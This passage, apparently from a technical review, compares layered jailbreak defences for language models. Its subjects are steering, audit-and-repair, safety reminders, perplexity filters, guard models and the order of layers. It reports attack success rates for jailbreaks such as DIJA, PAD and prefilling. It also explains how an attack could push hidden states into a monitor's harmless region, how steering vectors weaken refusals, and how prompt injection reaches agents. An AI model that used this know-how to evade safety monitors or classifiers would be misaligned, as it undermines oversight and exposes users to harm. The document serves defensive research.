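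$$\mathbf{h}_j \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_j + g_t\,\alpha\,r\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{steer}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $r$ adjusts for the usual size of hidden states at that layer. Unlike SAD's first push, this one depends on how risky the draft looks, so a harmless answer should get little or no steering. It can also fade during a refill if the new text starts to look safe.

The defence's effect varied greatly between attacks. On LLaDA, it cut the success rate of a fixed jailbreak passage attached to the request from 32.7–51.2% to 0.7–2.4%, depending on the set of requests. The success rate of persuasive rewordings fell from 6.2–13.6% to 4.2–8.1%. DIJA still succeeded 63.4–70.1% of the time, down from 85.5–89.0%.

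On Dream, the defence had almost no effect on DIJA. With JailbreakBench requests, the two judges' scores averaged 35.8% without the defence and 36.0% with it. Refusals of harmless questions in XSTest fell from 33% to 24%, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the defence is selective. But their judge would also count irrelevant answers to blanked prompts as compliance.

The ablation, which used DIJA on LLaDA, makes it possible to test whether steering and remasking combine:

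| What the defence did | DIJA success on LLaDA |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.5% |
| Steered, but never remasked | 84.0% |
| Remasked the block and prompt, without steering | 73.5% |
| Steered and remasked, but left the prompt intact | 82.0% |
| Everything | 63.4% |

The second row comes from the test without the classifier. Nothing could trigger a repair in that test, so the figure should show the effect of steering alone.

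If steering and remasking acted independently, attack success with both would be 84.0 × 73.5 / 85.5, or 72.2%. With the full defence, it was about nine points lower. Steering lowered attack success by 1.5 points on its own but by 10.1 points when added to remasking. With 100 requests and some variation between runs, the nine-point gap is only suggestive evidence that the two work better together than independence would predict.

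A real interaction is still plausible, because DIJA's fixed sentences counteract steering in the blanks, and the repair removes most of those sentences. The fourth row supports this explanation, because steering and remasking together achieved little when the prompt stayed intact. SAD could be tested in a similar way by switching it on during DiffuGuard's refill and comparing the result with the usual early window.

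### When guidance and audit share a blind spot

Two defences that rely on the same signal tend to miss the same attacks. On LLaDA, the gate and the classifier that triggers the repair both use hidden states from layer 18, and both were built from WildJailbreak examples. A jailbreak that makes those states look harmless could therefore keep the gate closed and prevent the repair.

The settings for Dream may cause another problem. They put the steering at layer 14, the gate at layer 17 and the classifier at layer 20, but the paper describes the gate as coming before the steering, so that one pass through the model is enough. With these settings, the classifier also reads hidden states that the steering may already have altered. Steering could then cause the classifier to label a harmful draft safe without making its words safe. This might contribute to the poor result under DIJA, and comparing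 how often the classifier fires with steering on and off would test it.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, made a general argument about such failures. It concerns autoregressive models and prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. One of the defences it covers is AlphaSteer, an existing method that tries to steer only when a prompt looks harmful:

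$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\,\boldsymbol{\Delta}\,\mathbf{P}\mathbf{h}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{P}$ removes the part of a hidden state that ordinary requests share, $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ turns what is left into a push towards refusal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Suppose hidden states have two numbers and ordinary requests vary only in the first. $\mathbf{P}$ then keeps only the second. If a request for the bakery's recipe has the hidden state (3, 4), it gets a strong push. If an attacker can move the same request's hidden state to (3, 0.2), the push is only a twentieth as large.

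Mitra argues that any defence of this type, which decides whether to act by comparing one layer's hidden state with a harmless reference, can't detect an attack that puts the state inside that reference. Checking again at every token doesn't help while the state still looks harmless. This conditional claim is correct, and close to true by definition, but it doesn't show that real attacks can produce such states.

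Mitra proposed to cover the gap by pairing AlphaSteer with a second defence, a response halt. A small classifier reads the hidden states of the first five tokens the model writes. If they look harmful, the software stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. AlphaSteer is meant to handle attacks that disguise the request, and the halt to handle answers the attacker has already started. The halt audits the model's writing but blocks the answer instead of repairing it.

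The paper originally reported that the pair stopped nearly every attack. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the finding that AlphaSteer misses prefilling attacks. There is therefore no reliable figure for how much each defence adds to the other, or for how many attacks get past both.

Pairing defences that look at different evidence is still reasonable. An attacker would have to make the prompt look harmless and keep the model's first words from looking harmful. But the halt also relies on hidden states at one layer, so an attack aimed at those five tokens could evade it in the same way. A judge that reads the text would be less likely to fail against the same attack.

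### When steering helps the attacker

Operators also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tone or format, and this can weaken the model's refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested six autoregressive models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They made each steering vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one showing a trait such as openness or sycophancy and the other its opposite. The vector is the average difference between the model's hidden states for the two kinds of answer, and adding it to the hidden states strengthens the trait.

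They then sent the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, either in plain form or inside one of two simple jailbreaks. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually under 15 points. One exception was Qwen2.5 14B, which gave unsafe answers to 4% of plain requests without steering and 42% when steered towards a trait called self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak to that steering raised the figure to 80%.

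The angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the danger better than the name of the trait, which was a poor guide. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, for instance, made the models safer. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, and vectors that pointed against it made jailbreaks more successful. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between alignment with the refusal direction and the effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no clear relationship.

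This suggests a simple remedy. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the operator can remove the overlap before steering:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\perp} = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}.$$

In the five larger models, this correction reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5 14B under one jailbreak, steering still changed attack success by an average of 17.4 points, compared with 20.6 before the correction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, or that later layers may recreate the component that the correction removed. In either case, the overlap is much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for making them safe.

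The same geometry limits steering as a defence. A vector aligned with the refusal direction lowered attack success, but it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests. A gate like the one in Lee and colleagues' defence could limit these extra refusals if it keeps steering off for ordinary users.

Even steering a model towards a particular output format can weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. The bakery might steer its chatbot to answer in JSON, a structured data format, so that the ordering system can read the replies. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that with a JSON steering vector applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat, one automated attack succeeded on 88.75% of 400 HarmBench requests, well above its rate without steering. A vector meant to make models more compliant raised another attack's success rate from 20% to 34%, but with only 50 requests that difference could be chance.

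Steering of this kind could also disrupt an audit that reads hidden states, because its classifier was trained on the model without steering. A change the bakery makes for its ordering system could make both refusals less likely and harmful drafts harder to detect. The operator should repeat the attack tests and recheck the audit's threshold whenever it adds or changes a steering vector for any purpose.

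## Adding safety prompts, filters and guard models

A self-reminder adds only a few sentences to the system prompt, yet in tests by Li and colleagues it protected three of the four diffusion models slightly better than DiffuGuard did. Averaged over the six attack settings, attack success with the reminder alone was 30.36% on LLaDA, 28.19% on LLaDA-1.5 and 39.65% on MMaDA, which is 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower than with DiffuGuard alone. DiffuGuard did much better on the fourth model, Dream, where attack success was 7.57%, compared with 34.01% for the reminder.

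The reminder worked best against jailbreaks that don't fix any text in the answer. Averaged over those four settings and all four models, attack success was 23.4% with no defence, 18.4% with DiffuGuard, 11.3% with the reminder and 8.0% with both. If users can't place text inside the model's answer, the reminder alone would provide about four fifths of the reduction from using both.

### DiffuGuard with a self-reminder

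PAD and DIJA, which do fix parts of the answer, gave much more varied results. The table shows attack success (%), and the last column gives the rate that would remain if the two defences failed independently.

| Model and attack | No defence | Reminder | DiffuGuard | Both | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.65 | 30.58 | 59.62 | 24.42 | 19.5 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.65 | 97.50 | 51.92 | 39.04 | 51.3 |
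| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 87.69 | 15.00 | 56.15 | 12.12 | 9.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 97.88 | 97.31 | 51.54 | 19.04 | 51.2 |
| MMaDA, PAD | 99.23 | 78.08 | 61.54 | 37.69 | 48.4 |
| MMaDA, DIJA | 98.85 | 98.27 | 53.85 | 39.23 | 53.5 |
| Dream, PAD | 99.23 | 98.65 | 31.15 | 37.31 | 31.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 99.23 | 97.69 | 6.94 | 14.26 | 6.8 |

On LLaDA-1.5 under DIJA, the reminder lowered attack success by only 0.6 points on its own, but by 32.5 points when added to DiffuGuard. One possible explanation is that the reminder steers the model towards a refusal when it regenerates text. During ordinary drafting, DIJA's planted sentences surround the blanks and outweigh the reminder. DiffuGuard's repair then discards nine tenths of the draft, and the model regenerates that text with the reminder still in its prompt.

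Such an effect was possible because many of the attacks that got past DiffuGuard on LLaDA probably did so when the repair failed, and a reminder could help those repairs succeed. But this is a conjecture. Testing it would require counting how many repairs end in a refusal with and without the reminder.

On Dream, adding the reminder to DiffuGuard raised average attack success from 7.57% to 9.44%. The whole increase came from PAD and DIJA. Some of the rise under PAD may be noise, because DiffuGuard alone scored 34.04% in a second run. The rise under DIJA is harder to dismiss, because DiffuGuard alone scored 7.71% in the second run, far below the 14.26% with the reminder.

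With the reminder alone, Dream gave safe answers to only about 2% of the DIJA prompts, so the reminder produced few refusals. The repair might have overwritten some of them, but that can't explain much here.

Another possibility is that the reminder made the audit less sensitive. If the software adds the same reminder to both the bare request and the full jailbreak, the shared text pulls their average hidden states closer together. In the earlier bakery example, the averages were (3, 4) and (4.8, 1.4), and the divergence was 0.2. Suppose a reminder averaging (4, 3) makes up half the tokens in each prompt. The averages become (3.5, 3.5) and (4.4, 2.2), and the divergence falls to about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.1.

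The reminder could also make the audit less sensitive on the LLaDA models, but they respond to the reminder much more strongly than Dream does, which could outweigh that loss. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they added the reminder to both prompts, so this is also a guess. An operator can avoid the problem by setting the audit's threshold with the reminder switched on.

Yusuf and colleagues confirmed part of this pattern with requests from WildJailbreak. The reminder cut PAD's success rate from 45.6% to 15.6% on LLaDA and from 43.6% to 10.8% on LLaDA-1.5, but had almost no effect on DIJA. Adding their own guidance method, the Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), to the reminder lowered PAD's success rate by a further 3.8 points on LLaDA and 3.6 on LLaDA-1.5. The drop on LLaDA-1.5 is about what would be expected if the two defences acted independently, and the drop on LLaDA is somewhat smaller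 than that. They did not test the reminder with DiffuGuard, so the result for that combination on LLaDA-1.5 still comes from a single experiment.

### Adding a perplexity filter

In Li and colleagues' tests, a perplexity filter on prompts stopped few attacks. It lowered the average attack success rate across the four models from 47.9% to 41.9%, and DIJA still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. However, it reduced GCG's success rate on MMaDA from 27.40% to zero.

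Yusuf and colleagues got a very different result for DIJA. The table shows attack success (%) on WildJailbreak requests, measured by HarmBench's classifier.

| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | Filter | Filter and SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6 | 29.6 | 41.3 | 37.7 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5 | 57.4 | 12.2 | 11.9 |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 43.6 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 30.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 64.3 | 62.8 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
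| Dream, PAD | 15.4 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 14.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7 | 54.8 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

The two filters have the same name but probably differ in most other ways. Li and colleagues scored prompts with LLaMA-2-7B. Yusuf and colleagues describe using a model such as GPT-2 to score the prompt, the answer or both, then rejecting or regenerating anything that scores above a threshold. They don't give the threshold, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

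Under DIJA, few attacks still succeeded once the filter was in place, so SAD lowered attack success by at most 1.5 more points. This doesn't explain the result for PAD on LLaDA, where 41.3% of attacks still succeeded with the filter, yet adding it shrank SAD's effect from 16.0 points to 3.6. If the filter regenerates improbable answers, it may have rejected some of the safe but unusual text that SAD produced and kept a more fluent harmful version. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check in the logs.

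Neither group combined the filter with DiffuGuard. A filter on the finished answer could help, because it would probably catch most of the broken text that DiffuGuard leaves on Dream. The user would then get a plain refusal instead of fragments. A filter on the prompt is harder to recommend, because one such filter refused many ordinary queries in the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

### More caution or better discrimination

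A defence can lower attack success by making a model refuse more of everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, separated this effect from a real improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They asked models whether they would comply with a request or refuse it, and recorded the probability of refusal. For each defence they then calculated the mean shift,

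$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{defended}}] - \mathbb{E}[p_{\text{undefended}}],$$

separately for harmful and harmless requests. They also measured whether the two groups' refusal probabilities had moved further apart.

Suppose the bakery's chatbot refuses requests for the recipe with an average probability of 0.4 and questions about opening hours with an average probability of 0.1. A defence that raises these to 0.6 and 0.3 has made the chatbot more cautious, while one that changes them to 0.6 and 0.05 has made it better at discriminating between the two.

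Safety reminders and safety training mostly made the models more cautious. Methods that rework the request, for example by having the model analyse the user's intention first, made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding random noise to the input had little effect on either.

Long and colleagues then combined defences on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter version on two test sets, one of which, MOSSBench, contains harmless requests designed to look harmful.

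| Defence | Harmful refused, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless answered, MM-SafetyBench | Harmful refused, MOSSBench | Harmless answered, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 98% | 14% | 97% |
| Reminder | 12% | 96% | 32% | 96% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Intention analysis | 7% | 98% | 20% | 99% |
| Reminder and fine-tuning | 56% | 93% | 61% | 72% |
| Reminder and intention analysis | 36% | 97% | 51% | 86% |

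Combining the reminder with fine-tuning improved safety the most, but it also led to the most refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench. If the two defences worked independently, the pair would be expected to refuse about 25% of harmful requests on MM-SafetyBench. It refused 56%, possibly because an instruction to be careful works better on a model that has learned how to refuse.

Long and colleagues recommend pairing a cautious defence with a discriminating one for a better balance. The MM-SafetyBench results support this, but the MOSSBench results don't. There, the model answered at least 96% of harmless requests with either the reminder or intention analysis alone, but only 86% with both. On the 13-billion-parameter version, adding intention analysis to the reminder raised refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests only from 47% to 49%, and lowered the share of harmless requests answered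 by the same two points.

Adding a second reminder that put safety ahead of helpfulness achieved very little. Refusals stayed at 12% on MM-SafetyBench and fell from 32% to 27% on MOSSBench.

The study covers defences that change the model or its input. It excludes external filters and defences that repair a finished answer, so its two categories apply to audit-and-repair only by analogy. A reminder raises caution on every request, while an audit helps distinguish jailbreaks from harmless requests if it is triggered mainly by jailbreaks. This is a reason to combine the two and to measure how often harmless requests trigger the audit.

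### Guard models before and after the answer

Guard models can screen answers as well as requests. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of both kinds of guard with safety prompts on ordinary autoregressive models. They chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models, gave each a budget of 5 to 80 queries per request, and counted a success if any query worked.

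The table gives the average reduction in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. A 90% reduction leaves a tenth of the original successes. Utility is the change in how often another model rated the defended model's answers to ordinary questions above a reference model's.

| Defences | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility | Size of the guards (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
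| Two guards on the request | 82.3% | −7.0% | 20.1 billion |
| Two guards on the answer | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15 billion |
| All four | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion |
| All four, a self-reminder and a third guard on the answer | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion |
| Three guards on the request | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 billion |
| Two small guards on the request | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion |

The guards that check the request let through 17.7% of the attacks that originally succeeded, and those that check the answer let through 16.3%. If their misses were independent, the four guards together would let through 2.9%. They actually let through 5.4%, nearly twice as much, so the two sets tend to miss the same attacks.

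The real overlap is probably larger than this calculation suggests. Beating both sets together requires a single query that passes both, whereas different queries can beat each set in the separate tests. Independent misses would therefore leave less than 2.9%. Some of the overlap may come from averaging over five attacks, if both sets are weak against the same one.

The two sets' false alarms overlap too, so the four guards together reduced utility by 7.8%, barely more than either set alone. If the two losses had compounded independently, the reduction would have been about 14%. The main drawback of adding the second set is the extra computing. The four guards together have 35.1 billion parameters, far more than many of the models they might protect, and they added 0.48 seconds per answer. The largest combination added 2.16 seconds.

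Using several different guards may matter more than placing them at two different points. Three guards on the request did almost as well as four spread over both points. They used less computation but reduced utility more.

A guard that relies on a different signal can add more protection than you would expect from its performance alone. The perplexity filter by itself reduced attack success by only 19.2%. Added to PromptGuard, a small guard with 86 million parameters, it raised the reduction from 54.0% to 69.6%, compared with the 63% expected if the two worked independently. But it also raised the utility loss from 0.8% to 9.1%. Added to three guard models, it increased protection by just 1.2 points and reduced utility by 1.6 points.

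Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with different harmful requests. The four guards reduced attack success by 92.3% and 96.1%. They also blocked 8.0% and 7.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, none of which the undefended models had refused. The two small guards blocked only 1.2% of those questions but reduced utility more on ordinary questions. A single test of harmless requests would therefore have misranked the two sets of guards for some users.

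The researchers left out defences that revise an answer, as audit-and-repair does, so every guard here either blocks text or lets it through. They also selected the attacks on undefended models, so the 94.6% figure is optimistic when attackers know about the guards.

### When layers interfere

*Defense Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results for stacking defences, but on a related problem. It studied indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, message or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a legitimate task. It tested 13 defences alone and in combinations of up to four, with 40 harmless runs and 240 attacked runs for each combination.

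Without a defence, attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. Combining two defences that change or filter text lowered attack success by only 0.3 points on average, compared with the stronger of the two alone. Combining a text defence with one that restricts or checks the agent's tools lowered it by 0.5 points. The agent's success at harmless tasks fell by 19.8 points with two text defences and by 16.0 points with the mixed pairs, compared with whichever single defence preserved it better.

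Those figures somewhat overstate the downside of adding a layer, because the defence with the fewest successful attacks may not be the one with the most completed tasks. Pairs that included a tool restriction or check also had little room to improve, since the stronger defence already held attack success to about 2%. Limited room for improvement doesn't explain the results for pairs of text defences, where attacks still succeeded 7.1% of the time.

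One pair of defences worked better than the averages suggest. Marking the boundaries of outside text left attack success at 11.2%, and restricting the agent's tools left it at 4.2%. Combining the two lowered it to 0.4%, and the agent still completed 77.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 80.0% when undefended. A stack of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks tailored to each complete stack, the pair and the four-defence stack both let through 8.0%, so the extra layers gave no added protection against those attacks.

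Three of the researchers read the records of the 38 failed tasks. They attributed 30 failures to interactions between defences and only six to a single defence. In one case from a related test, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence adds markers to outside text. Another removes anything that looks like a command, but skips strings shorter than eight characters. The title has only seven characters, but the markers made it long enough to be checked, so the second defence deleted "Help" and the agent wrote "me". Running the two defences in the opposite order fixed the problem in all four attempts.

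Jailbreak defences can interfere with each other in similar ways. If one layer paraphrases the user's message before DiffuGuard's audit compares it with the core request, the audit measures the paraphrase rather than the original message. If a critic receives only a cleaned-up draft, it may miss what was wrong with the original. Passing the missing information along can help. Chen and colleagues found that keeping a record of where cleaned text had come from raised the four-defence stack's completion of harmless tasks from 5% to 35%, with attack success still at zero.

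### What deployed systems do

The controls that companies documented for their coding agents in 2026 restrict actions instead of repairing text. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex combines tool permissions with a sandbox that limits what the agent's programs can reach. Anthropic's Claude Code requires approval before some actions.

Companies can also change how they treat a user after flagged requests. Luo and Han, citing a 2026 Anthropic help page, give the example of applying stronger filters to accounts with repeated violations. This affects the user's later requests but doesn't determine what happens to the flagged answer.

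Layers like these make commercial systems hard to study from outside. In Luo and Han's pilot runs, attacks on the strongest proprietary models almost never succeeded, which they attribute to the providers' internal safety mechanisms. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a refusal came from the model, a guard model or an account-level filter, so they can't measure how much each layer adds.

### Choosing the order of layers

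For guards that only block or pass, order doesn't affect which requests get through. It affects only cost. Suppose two guards cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and reject shares $r_1$ and $r_2$ of all requests. Running guard 1 first costs $c_1+(1-r_1)c_2$ on average, and this is the cheaper order when

$$\frac{c_1}{r_1} < \frac{c_2}{r_2}.$$

Running the guards in the better order saves little compute on ordinary traffic, at most about 5% if each guard rejects 5% of requests. Running both at once would shorten the wait.

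Order matters more for layers that change text. Luo and Han combined a self-reminder with ICD, a defence that also changes the prompt. Applying the reminder first reduced attack success by 21.9% and utility by 9.7%. Applying ICD first reduced attack success by 30.5% and utility by 13.9%.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested the common rule that defences should be placed at different stages to avoid conflicts, using security, privacy and fairness defences for classifiers. On 30 combinations, the rule predicted which would work with a balanced accuracy of 36%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The paper's own method reached 86% by checking whether a later defence undoes the changes an earlier one made, or removes something the earlier one relies on. The paper didn't test jailbreak defences, but the same checks are useful here.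 For instance, DiffuGuard's repair can undo both the effect of earlier guidance and a refusal that a reminder produced.

For a system that includes audit-and-repair, this suggests the following procedure:

1. Write down what each layer reads and what it changes. Keep the user's original message available to every later check, even if another layer rewrites it.
2. Add the self-reminder first, because it is cheap and often does much of the work. Then set the audit's threshold with the reminder switched on.
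3. Put guards that read only the request before drafting, so that a blocked request costs no generation. Leave out any guard that refuses too many real users' messages.
4. Run guidance during drafting, then the audit, then the repair. If the repair generates new text, test whether guidance should run again during the refill.
5. Put a guard after the last layer that can change the answer, and refuse if the repaired text fails. Choose a guard that relies on a different signal from the audit, to reduce the chance that both miss the same attack.
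6. Test the complete system, then switch off one layer at a time and swap the order of any layers that change text. Remove a layer if attack success barely rises without it. Repeat the test with attacks designed against the whole stack, since a layer that looks redundant against fixed attacks may still be needed against those.
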